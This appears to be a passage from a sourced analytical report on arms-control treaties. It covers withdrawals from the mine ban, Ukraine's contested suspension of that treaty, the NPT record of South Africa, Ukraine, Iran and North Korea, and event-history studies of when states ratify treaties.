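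Poland's plan is by far the largest, at 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number the treaty's parties have destroyed since 1999. Production could begin as early as the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Common Dreams also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Poland might export mines to Ukraine. Poland is now free to sell them, but Ukraine is still a party and would break the treaty by accepting them.

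Whether the mines will make these countries safer is disputed. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that Poland's government had produced no data showing that anti-personnel mines stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026) reports that military experts instead credit several layers of obstacles. Dalmacija Danas' *Hrvatska nakon gotovo 30 godina završila razminiranje* reports that Croatia's interior minister, Davor Božinović, told the parties that minefields had not decided his country's 1995 offensives. He added that Croatia understood why some countries were leaving.

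Ukrainians draw the opposite lesson from their 2023 offensive, which stalled in Russian minefields. Those fields mixed anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, with anti-personnel mines, which slow the soldiers sent to clear a path. Leaving the treaty therefore lets the five countries add anti-personnel mines to obstacles they could already build. This may be worthwhile on a long border with few defenders, but none of the five has published an estimate of how much the mines would add. The five countries promised to respect the laws of war and to keep funding mine clearance abroad.

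The other parties noted the exits "with regret" and recognised them as an exercise of sovereignty. They had few other options, because the five states had followed the withdrawal procedure exactly.

### Ukraine's case for suspension

The treaty entered into force for Ukraine on 1 June 2006. Ukraine had inherited millions of Soviet mines and had until June 2010 to destroy them, but it missed the deadline. *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025) gives the declared stock as 6.4 million in 2006, 5.9 million in 2013 and 3.4 million in 2020. Ukraine thus destroyed mines faster after Russia first attacked it in 2014 than it had in peacetime. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

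The two lawyers also report that Ukraine wrote to the UN Secretary-General in 2016 and 2018 to ask for a solution for a party attacked by a non-party, and that it got no response. By then Ukraine was in an armed conflict, so Article 20 already prevented it from withdrawing.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian forces reportedly fired rockets carrying small PFM anti-personnel mines around Izium, a city that Russian troops then held. Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement on compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) that the treaty's parties were still waiting for an answer. In late 2024 the United States announced that it was sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines.

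President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June 2025 that called for withdrawal from the mine ban. Under Article 20, a withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended, so the foreign ministry chose suspension. Parliament approved it on 15 July with the votes of 299 of the 334 members present, and no party objected. Ukraine notified the UN three days later in a single sentence that relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. According to the law's explanatory note, suspension would allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" until the threat had passed. Ukraine intends to resume its obligations afterwards.

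Article 20 of the mine ban treaty covers withdrawal but does not mention suspension, so Ukraine argues that the general law of treaties governs suspension. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine contends that it joined the mine ban relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it as it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. It argues that peace with Russia was therefore an essential basis of its consent, and that it could not have foreseen a full-scale invasion or what it describes as a Russian plan to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation.

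The foreign ministry made a separate argument based on self-defence. According to Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, the ministry said that mass use of mines had given Russia an "asymmetric advantage" and that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter. In April 2026 the ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said the decision was about protecting Ukrainians "here and now" and was not a matter of reciprocity, as LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported. Ukraine had good reason not to claim reciprocity, because Russia had never joined the treaty and so had not broken it.

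### The legal replies

Critics answered that the negotiators had already decided what should happen in a war. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025) points out that the words "under any circumstances" come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and apply in war as well as peace. It also argues that the ban on reservations prevents states from making exceptions for themselves, and that the wartime clause in Article 20 would be pointless if a state could get around it by calling its exit a suspension. In the critics' view, Ukraine need not have foreseen this particular war, because it could foresee some war and accepted the ban anyway. They add that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention keeps the outbreak of hostilities outside the scope of Article 62.

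Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, is more sympathetic to Ukraine in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), but he reaches much the same result. He accepts that a state allowed to withdraw from a treaty should also be able to take the milder step of suspending it, but argues that the suspension must then meet the conditions for withdrawal and cannot take effect before the war ends. He finds that none of the Vienna Convention's other grounds fits. Russia cannot breach a treaty it never joined, and even if it were a party, the Vienna Convention protects humanitarian provisions from suspension over a breach. Ukraine is also able to observe the ban, however difficult that may be.

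Kolb leaves open whether a state could invoke changed circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention excludes changes that the parties actually foresaw, not those they merely could have foreseen, and he thinks the imbalance with Russia might qualify as a fundamental change. However, no international tribunal has upheld such a claim since the Convention came into force, and a ban on using a weapon is meant to apply in wartime. Even a valid claim would not take effect at once, because the Convention's notice period would apply.

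Ukraine has a weak case under Article 62. The treaty includes a rule for parties at war, and Ukraine knew when it ratified in 2005 that Russia had not joined. Ukraine did not expect an invasion on this scale, but the treaty makes no exception for the scale of a war.

The self-defence argument has a different problem, which is that a right to use force in self-defence does not include a right to use every weapon. If it did, a victim of aggression could lawfully use nerve gas. The International Law Commission's articles on war and treaties do little to support Ukraine's case, since they give priority to a treaty's own wartime provisions.

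Belgium, Austria and Switzerland formally objected on 17 October 2025, three months after the date of Ukraine's claimed suspension, and Norway, Colombia and others followed. The parties met in Geneva in December without Ukraine and declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". They also called on Ukraine "as a State Party" to engage with them. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, had argued that any other answer would open a "back door" for governments to drop their duties in wartime, according to its *States Parties Affirm*.

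The parties imposed no penalty on Ukraine. They invited it to a "cooperative dialogue" and, at the same meeting, welcomed its updated plan for clearing mined land. Zavorotko and Plotnikov argue that such meetings cannot judge violations, and that Ukraine would be unlikely to treat the parties' opinion as authoritative after they had ignored its warnings for years. Under the Vienna Convention, an objecting state could have taken the dispute to conciliation from October 2026, but the result would not have been binding.

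### Mines in use

Ukraine was using mines before it made its legal argument. Landmine Monitor has reported new use by Ukrainian forces since 2022, its editors said in UN Geneva's recording *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). The 2026 edition finds that Ukraine acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including types that drones drop. One volunteer group, DrukArmy, has mass-produced a 3D-printed mine called "Wing" since at least June 2025, a month before the suspension. That detail comes from the Russian state agency TASS's account of the report, *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026), but other accounts of the same edition also describe 3D-printed Ukrainian mines. Ukraine still holds more than three million of the mines it should have destroyed by 2010.

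Russia has used mines far more widely than Ukraine. Landmine Monitor has documented at least thirteen types in the war, and Ukraine counts some 23 per cent of its territory as contaminated by mines and other explosives. Ukraine is in breach of the mine ban, but Russia is not because it never joined. Russia's conduct may still violate the general rules of war against indiscriminate weapons.

Cambodia and Thailand, both parties to the treaty, have handled accusations of mine use within it. Since July 2025 Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying new mines on their disputed border, where mines injured Thai soldiers. Cambodia denies it. Both countries sent delegations to the December 2025 meeting and put their cases to the committee that oversees compliance, and neither has tried to leave or suspend the treaty. In November 2026 Landmine Monitor still listed the reported use as unconfirmed. In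 denying the accusation, Cambodia accepts that the ban applies to it, whereas Ukraine contends that it is not bound for now.

The parties met again in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and debated the changed security situation, among other subjects. Days earlier, Landmine Monitor had cited the December 2025 declaration as the parties' ruling on Ukraine's suspension of the treaty.

### What the wartime rule changed

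Article 20 has kept Ukraine in the treaty, but Ukraine has still used mines in the war. In the terms of the race dilemma, detection was almost certain, since Ukrainian units posted pictures of their mines online, but the penalty was almost nothing. Ukraine's partners objected by letter and continued to arm it. No government was going to punish a country for defending itself against an invasion that most governments condemned. Remaining a party still has some effect, because Ukraine has to justify its mines to the other parties, its clearance duties continue, and it will not need to rejoin after the war.

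The rule affected countries at peace differently. A state that fears an attack can leave only if it gives notice at least six months before the attack, so if it waits for clearer signs of danger, it may be too late. The five states that left gave notice in time. However much Ukraine's predicament influenced them, a clause meant to hold states to the ban in wartime gave them a reason to leave early. Without that clause, they would have had less reason to hurry, but Ukraine could have left lawfully in 2022.

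Kolb worries that states may refuse to join such treaties for fear of being bound by them when a non-party attacks. Lebanon's case is slight evidence against this. It joined during fighting on its territory, and if it counts as a party to that conflict, it cannot leave until the conflict ends.

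## Nuclear commitments through changes of government: South Africa, Ukraine and Iran

Any party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can leave on three months' notice, even while under attack, whereas a state at war cannot leave the mine ban treaty until the fighting ends. Only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving the NPT, though members have gone through revolutions, collapses and transfers of power. South Africa's apartheid government gave up its bombs and joined shortly before it lost power, and the opponents who succeeded it kept the commitment. Ukraine, a new state, gave up weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In Iran, the revolutionaries kept the Shah's commitment, and Israel and the United States have since bombed plants that were under NPT inspection.

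### What the NPT requires

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other party promises not to make or acquire them. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges the parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Many people call this exchange a "grand bargain", but *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) shows that some states also needed a push before they would ratify. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all have nuclear weapons.

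The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through a system called safeguards, under which each non-nuclear party reports its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify the reports. The agency's 35-nation board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto a response.

Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and describe those events. The withdrawing state alone decides whether its reasons are sufficient.

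### South Africa dismantles its bombs

South Africa started its weapons programme in the 1970s and had built six bombs by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. In February 1990 de Klerk ordered them dismantled. Technicians melted down the highly enriched uranium and destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa acceded to the NPT on 10 July 1991, but de Klerk did not disclose the bombs to parliament until March 1993. In April 1994 Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) won the first election open to all races.

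South Africa had to disarm before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA therefore had to verify the disarmament after the fact. Its inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium in store and found them broadly consistent. They also watched South Africa fill in the test shafts it had drilled in the Kalahari Desert. Verification went far better than it later did in Assad's Syria, mainly because the South African government opened its records and sites to inspectors.

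In 1993 de Klerk said that South Africa had given up its bombs because the threat to the country had receded and the weapons had become an obstacle to its foreign relations. South Africa had feared a Soviet-backed attack through Angola, where Cuba kept some 50,000 troops. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw them, and a year later Moscow was losing its allies in Eastern Europe. The bombs were also of little use without the Cold War, because South Africa had planned to reveal them if it faced defeat, so that Western governments would step in to prevent a nuclear war. But the last Cuban troops left Angola only in May 1991, more than a year after the order to dismantle the bombs, and a government worried mainly about invasion could have waited for them to go.

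The evidence that South Africa disarmed to return to world trade is weaker than it looks. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on the day South Africa joined the NPT, but Congress had tied those sanctions to apartheid, through conditions such as the release of political prisoners, and de Klerk could have met them without giving up the bombs. The NPT did matter for nuclear trade, which the United States had banned separately, and South Africa had struggled to buy fuel for its nuclear power station near Cape Town. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, and a secret arsenal would have been a liability if anyone had exposed it.

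Many outsiders suspected that de Klerk's government also wanted to keep the bomb from the ANC. The government denied this, and the evidence is circumstantial. De Klerk legalised the ANC and released Mandela in the same month that he ordered the dismantling, and he kept the programme secret while negotiating with them. But South Africa kept the uranium, under IAEA safeguards, so the new government inherited the part of a weapon that is hardest to make. This is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, because a government set on denying its successors a bomb would have sent the uranium abroad.

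These motives are compatible. The end of the war in Angola explains why South Africa had little to lose by giving up its bombs, but the approach of majority rule better explains why it hurried and shredded documents.

The ANC had its own reasons to keep the commitment. Its allies had campaigned against the apartheid government's bomb for years, and Abdul Minty, who led that campaign from exile, later represented South Africa at the IAEA. Mandela's government supported making the NPT permanent in 1995, when its original 25-year term ran out, and South Africa's example helped to persuade other African states to join. Later governments refused American requests to give up the uranium but left it under inspection. The change of government was an easy test of the treaty because the new government already wanted to keep the commitment.

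### Ukraine and the Soviet warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, along with 176 intercontinental missiles, several dozen heavy bombers and thousands of short-range weapons. Only Russia and the United States had larger nuclear arsenals. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. That month Ukraine promised to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, but it did not join until 5 December 1994, and the last warheads left in June 1996.

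Ukraine could not fire the long-range weapons because the command in Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine administered the bases, and its parliament claimed ownership of the warheads in 1993. Whether Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons is disputed. It had nuclear scientists and a factory that had built some of the missiles. But it had no plant for making or servicing warheads, which deteriorate over time, and the missiles were designed to reach North America, not targets a few hundred kilometres away. Taking control would probably have taken a year or more, and Russia and the United States would both have tried to stop it. Ukraine was poorly placed to resist them, with prices rising about a hundredfold in 1993 alone.

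In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads. The United States would pay Russia $60 million in advance to start the deliveries and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help it dismantle the missiles and silos.

Ukraine also wanted protection from Russia, and on the day it joined the NPT it received the Budapest Memorandum. Russia, Britain and the United States promised in it to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to threaten it, attack it or coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear power. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek immediate action from the UN Security Council. They agreed to consult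 if questions arose about these commitments.

The United States, Britain and Russia did not promise to defend Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for the promise to defend NATO allies, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means guarantees. Most of the undertakings repeated what the UN Charter required of every state. The memorandum's legal status is unclear. Ukraine registered it with the UN as a treaty in 2014, but American diplomats had said a matching memorandum with Belarus was not legally binding.

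### Judging the bargain after the invasions

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, after protests drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power in Kyiv. President Vladimir Putin argued that if this was a revolution, it had created a new state with which Russia had signed no binding agreements. Taft had rejected this reasoning in the Costa Rican case in 1923. Russia also applied it inconsistently, because it kept demanding repayment of a $3 billion loan it had made to Yanukovych's government. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the memorandum, but Russia did not attend. Zelensky asked again on 19 February 2022 and warned that if the request produced no result, Ukraine would have reason to doubt everything it had agreed in 1994. Russia invaded five days later.

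Many people in Ukraine now regard the disarmament as a mistake. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a nuclear deterrent because no Western state would protect it from Russia. Former president Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had pressed Ukraine to disarm. He also said Ukrainians did not believe Russia would have invaded if they had kept the weapons.

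Those who defend the decision reply that Ukraine never had a working deterrent. They argue that if it had refused to disarm in 1994, it would have been a poor, isolated country trying to take control of weapons it could not maintain, and Russia would have been tempted to attack before it succeeded. Disarmament brought fuel, money and Western support for Ukraine's independence.

Russia broke its promise by invading Ukraine, but that does not settle whether Ukraine could have kept the warheads. Defenders of the deal have the better evidence that it could not. Critics have a stronger case that Ukraine got too little in return, because it gave up its weapons permanently while Russia could break its promise at any time. In terms of the repeated race dilemma, Ukraine had given up its means of retaliating if Russia cheated. A binding commitment by other states to defend Ukraine might have made up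 for this, but the United States was unwilling to offer one.

Ukraine has stayed in the NPT despite Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022. It depends on Western weapons, and its nuclear power stations, which produce about half its electricity, have switched from Russian to Western fuel. Leaving the treaty would put both supplies at risk long before Ukraine could build a bomb.

### Iran keeps the Shah's treaty

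Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. The revolutionaries who overthrew him in 1979 founded an Islamic republic but did not renounce the treaty. Membership was a small burden on them at first, because they halted the Shah's nuclear power project and revived it only in the 1980s. Iran's current leaders still treat the Shah's ratification as Iran's own. In October 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, dated Iran's membership from 1970 and said that Iran had fully kept its obligations, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

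Iran's record does not support Baghaei's claim of full compliance. In the 1990s Iran ran undeclared experiments in separating plutonium, a bomb material. In 2002 an exile group exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. Iran then signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2006. That year the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to halt certain nuclear work and later imposed sanctions.

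A 2015 deal suspended those sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing it. The sanctions returned in 2025 after talks on restoring the deal failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

By then the IAEA had spent years asking Iran to explain uranium traces at sites it had not declared. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's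 director-general, replied that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The UN's *IAEA / IRAN AGREEMENT* (2025) records that Grossi welcomed Iran's "declared willingness not to leave the NPT". Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding that Iran account for its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

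### Where inspections and membership stand

The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's enriched uranium is. It estimates that before the first strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, to about 90 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms are at a single site.

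Of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station since February 2026, according to a Western statement to the IAEA board in November, quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The IAEA suggested in its November report that Iran restore access in "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

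Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says the bombing has made safe access "materially impossible". That may be true of the wrecked enrichment plants, but it does not explain why Iran shut inspectors out of nearly everything else. The IAEA counted 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not affected. Iran made a stronger argument in February 2026, when it told the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". A list of surviving uranium and its locations would reassure the other parties, but it would also show Israel and the United States what to bomb next. Iran, Russia and China have said that full inspections can resume only once the attacks and threats end.

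On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act. NPT members had already failed to agree on a response at their review conference in May. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes the conference as deadlocked over Iran. The first draft of the conference document mentioned Iran's non-compliance. Negotiators removed that and kept only a line that Iran must "never" develop nuclear weapons, but members did not agree on that either, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

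Pressure to leave the treaty has grown inside Iran. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider withdrawal, Xinhua reported. Members of parliament have registered withdrawal bills. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security commission, said parliament would pass one quickly once the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council has said that Iran might withdraw if the attacks resume.

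As of 5 December 2026, Iran is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its foreign minister, Araghchi, said that day in Doha that Iran had not changed its nuclear doctrine and was not considering withdrawal, according to Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate* (2026). But he also said that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear programme and that Iranians were debating the doctrine. Ghanem (2026), in *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*, treats this as a sign that the doctrine may change.

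Araghchi also said that a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by Ali Khamenei, the late supreme leader, remains in force. A new leader could revise this domestic commitment without notice, whereas leaving the NPT requires three months' formal notice.

The NPT never guaranteed its members protection from attack, but Araghchi's complaint still has merit. Israel, which has not joined the treaty, bombed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq remained a party while it built a secret weapons programme, partly beside buildings that inspectors visited. Bombing a state that accepts inspections gives it a reason to hide its work, whether or not it leaves the treaty.

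### North Korea and the price of leaving

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA found that it had done undeclared plutonium work. It suspended the notice that June, just before it took effect. In January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, it announced its withdrawal. Ford notes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that the other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. At their conferences, officials kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it or throwing it away would have meant taking a side.

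The notice period gave other governments a warning, but they did little in response. China kept the Security Council from acting until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the Council adopted sanctions between then and 2017. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, has proposed that the Council decide in advance to treat a withdrawal notice as a threat to peace, at least when the departing state has already violated its safeguards. The Council has not done so. Many non-nuclear states dislike adding obligations to a treaty they consider unequal.

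Ford supports deterring nearly all withdrawals but allows an exception. If American protection collapsed and Russia was about to overrun Estonia or Poland, he finds it hard to say that the threatened country must give up the nuclear option. He cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, which he reads as permitting nuclear use when a state's survival is at stake, but the judges said they could not reach a definite conclusion on that question. His exception is still a reasonable reading of Article X, which exists for governments that fear for their country's survival.

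### When a commitment outlasts its maker

A new government can keep a nuclear commitment much more easily if its predecessor has already disarmed. The ANC could honour the NPT by doing nothing, while breaking it would have meant rebuilding a weapons programme under inspection. Iran's rulers kept the ability to enrich uranium, so the question of whether to use it for a bomb returns with each crisis.

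The benefits of membership also matter, and suppliers have used them as leverage. O'Mahoney found that after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Canada made reactors for South Korea and uranium for Italy conditional on joining the NPT, and the United States led Japan to fear for its fuel supply. All three ratified within about two years. Iran now gets far less from membership, because sanctions are back and its plants have been bombed. It still has the Russian-built reactor at Bushehr, the only place where it has let inspectors in since February, and Russian and Chinese support at the Security Council. The Kremlin does not want it to leave the treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

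Publicly leaving the treaty also carries risks. In September 2026 Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, an Iranian member of parliament, warned that even announcing or debating a withdrawal could bring further harm, the Egyptian news site Vetogate reported. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. By that reasoning, a government can rationally stay in the treaty while keeping inspectors out, because the other parties have so far responded with resolutions, whereas a notice of withdrawal might provoke another attack.

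## What the statistical studies show about war, new governments and joining

Syria and Lebanon joined weapons treaties during wars, and South Africa joined one shortly before a change of government. Such cases attract attention partly because they are unusual, so they are weak evidence of how most states behave. Political scientists have tried to learn what is typical by comparing all the countries that could have joined a treaty, including those that joined late or stayed out. Much of this work covers the laws of war and international courts, and only some covers arms control.

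### How event history analysis works

The usual method is event history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study patient survival. A researcher follows each country year by year from the date a treaty opens, or from the country's independence if that came later. A country that ratifies in the sixth year contributes five observations in which it did not ratify and one in which it did, then drops out of the data. A country that never ratifies stays in until the study ends. The researcher then estimates how the chance of ratifying in a given year depends on past wars, wealth, type of government and other factors.

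The timing of joining matters because a list of members often shows very little. Almost every country now belongs to the Geneva Conventions, but some joined within a year and others took more than four decades.

Small yearly chances of ratifying add up over time. A country with a 14 per cent chance each year has about a 78 per cent chance of joining within ten years, and a country with a 2 per cent chance each year has about an 18 per cent chance.

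### Past wars and the Geneva Conventions

Wallace (2012), in *Regulating Conflict*, applied this method to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, and to their two 1977 Protocols. Protocol I extended the rules for international wars to anti-colonial struggles and gave guerrillas more protection. Protocol II covers civil wars. The data run to 2000.

War could make a country more or less willing to join a treaty. People who have suffered in a war may want rules for the next one, but their government may not want to be restricted. Wallace measured how much fighting each country had done in the previous ten years, counting only the kind of war each treaty regulates, and found that countries that had fought more joined later.

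| | 1949 Conventions | Protocol I | Protocol II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars counted | Between states | Insurgencies | Civil wars |
| Countries | 125 | 145 | 145 |
| Yearly chance of ratifying, average country | 14% | 4% | 3% |
| Coefficient for past war | −1.745 | −1.231 | −0.417 (not significant) |
| Change in yearly chance, little past war to much | −12 points | −5 points | −2 points (not significant) |
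| Change in yearly chance, new democracy | −11 points | +3 points (not significant) | +3 points (weak) |

A negative coefficient means a lower chance of ratifying in any year. The drop for Protocol I can exceed the 4 per cent average because that average is for a country with middling war experience, and peaceful countries start with a higher chance. The 12-point drop for the Conventions is a rough estimate, with a margin of error running from 0.2 to 18 points.

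Losers of recent wars joined the Conventions sooner than winners. West Germany and Japan ratified soon after regaining their independence, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took several years longer. Wallace found that winning or losing had no clear effect on joining the Protocols. He thinks that war itself makes governments want to keep their freedom to act, and notes that the Vietnam War influenced the American refusal to ratify Protocol I.

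The results for new governments are mixed. Wallace counted a country as a new democracy for up to ten years after it reached a high score on a standard scale. These countries were slower to join the Conventions. The estimates pointed to faster joining for the Protocols, but the effect was weak for Protocol II and not significant for Protocol I. A new democracy might join a treaty on civil war to restrain whoever takes power next, which would explain faster joining. The measure covers only changes towards democracy, so it would include South Africa after 1994 but not Iran after its 1979 revolution.

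The study has two relevant limits. The laws of war restrict how armies fight but mostly don't limit which weapons they own, so a government gives up less by joining than by destroying a class of weapons. Wallace also measured past war rather than war at the time of joining, so a country still fighting can have the same score as one that has been at peace for some years.

He tested for current danger, using a five-year average of military disputes short of war, and found no significant effect on joining the Conventions. He concluded that experience matters more than present threats. This conclusion does not carry over to leaving a treaty. The five states that left the mine ban cited a present threat from Russia, and none had fought a war on its own soil for decades.

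### Civil war and the International Criminal Court

Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, found a different pattern. The Court, created by a 1998 treaty, can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It does not recognise the immunity of presidents or ministers, so a government that joins exposes its own leaders to prosecution.

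They followed 189 countries quarter by quarter from 1998 to 2007, and about a hundred of these ratified. They counted a country as having had a recent civil war if fighting killed at least 25 people in battle in any year from 1990 to 1997. They then compared three groups with non-democracies that had had no such war:

- Non-democracies with a recent civil war were 2.8 times as likely to ratify in any quarter.
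- Democracies with a recent civil war were only 0.37 times as likely.
- Democracies without one were more than twelve times as likely.

The last figure depends heavily on how governments are sorted. It falls to 2.6 when a World Bank score for the rule of law replaces a rating of political freedom. The other two figures barely change.

Simmons and Danner attribute this to credibility. After a civil war, rebels have little reason to believe an autocrat who promises to stop committing atrocities, because no domestic court would punish him for breaking his word. Joining the Court makes the promise more credible because he then risks prosecution if he breaks it. A democracy with working courts gains less by joining and still risks prosecution.

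Simmons and Danner found that the pattern disappeared in civil wars still under way, when a government would most want rebels prosecuted. This counts against the objection that autocrats join to have their enemies prosecuted. The null result is also the closest these studies come to a direct test of joining during a war, and it gives no sign that ongoing fighting makes governments join a treaty sooner. Simmons and Danner also tested whether governments joined to constrain their successors. Unstable and transitional regimes with a recent civil war were no more likely to ratify than stable ones.

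Wallace disagrees with Simmons and Danner about the effect of past war, and the difference between democracies and autocracies does not fully explain why. Wallace tested whether the effect of war depended on the other variables in his models and found nothing significant. How the treaties are enforced is a better explanation. The Court has a prosecutor who can open a case without a government's permission, while the Protocols rely mostly on states to police themselves. A government that nobody trusts gains more from a promise that outsiders can enforce. By this reasoning, a treaty with inspectors, like the chemical weapons ban, should appeal to such governments more than the mine ban does. Syria is weak evidence for this, though, because Assad joined the chemical weapons ban under threat of attack and then cheated.

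### Nuclear treaties

Among studies of arms control itself, the one most like Wallace's is Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, an event history analysis of the 109 states eligible to join treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of whole regions, such as Latin America or Africa. Countries involved in military conflicts, and countries with nuclear resources of their own, were less likely to ratify. Countries that expected conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to. This makes sense because the treaties come with protocols in which the nuclear powers can promise not to use nuclear weapons against members. Danger therefore discouraged countries that might need a bomb from ratifying, but encouraged those that could get protection by renouncing one.

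According to O'Mahoney, *Leaders and Laggards* (2004), Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar's study of the NPT, considers a wide range of economic, security and political motives for joining. These include the combined effects of a dangerous environment and a defence pact, and of industrial development and high energy needs. O'Mahoney doubts that explanations of this general kind capture why states joined when they did, because they tend to leave out changes in how hard other countries push for membership.

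In February 1969 President Nixon ordered American officials not to press other governments to ratify the NPT. That policy changed only after India's 1974 nuclear test, when American and Canadian pressure over nuclear supplies helped bring Italy, Japan and South Korea into the treaty. Researchers using a model that includes only a country's own wars, wealth and government would attribute these decisions to the wrong cause.

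*Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* examines a newer treaty, a complete ban on nuclear weapons that 122 states adopted in 2017. It compares all 197 states that could join. At the time of the study, 68 had ratified, 27 had only signed, 40 had only voted for the text and 62 had done none of these. The study groups states by their circumstances and checks how consistently the states in each group committed to the treaty.

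States usually committed to the ban when they already belonged to a regional nuclear-free zone, more than half of their regional partners had signed, and they neither owned nuclear weapons nor relied on an ally's. Of the 83 states that met all three conditions, 13 did not commit. One was Singapore, which lets the American navy use its bases and had wanted the treaty to let each state decide whether to allow the transit of nuclear weapons. Of the 44 states that had nuclear weapons or an ally's nuclear protection, only Kazakhstan had ratified. A separate regression gave similar results and found no effect from local campaign groups.

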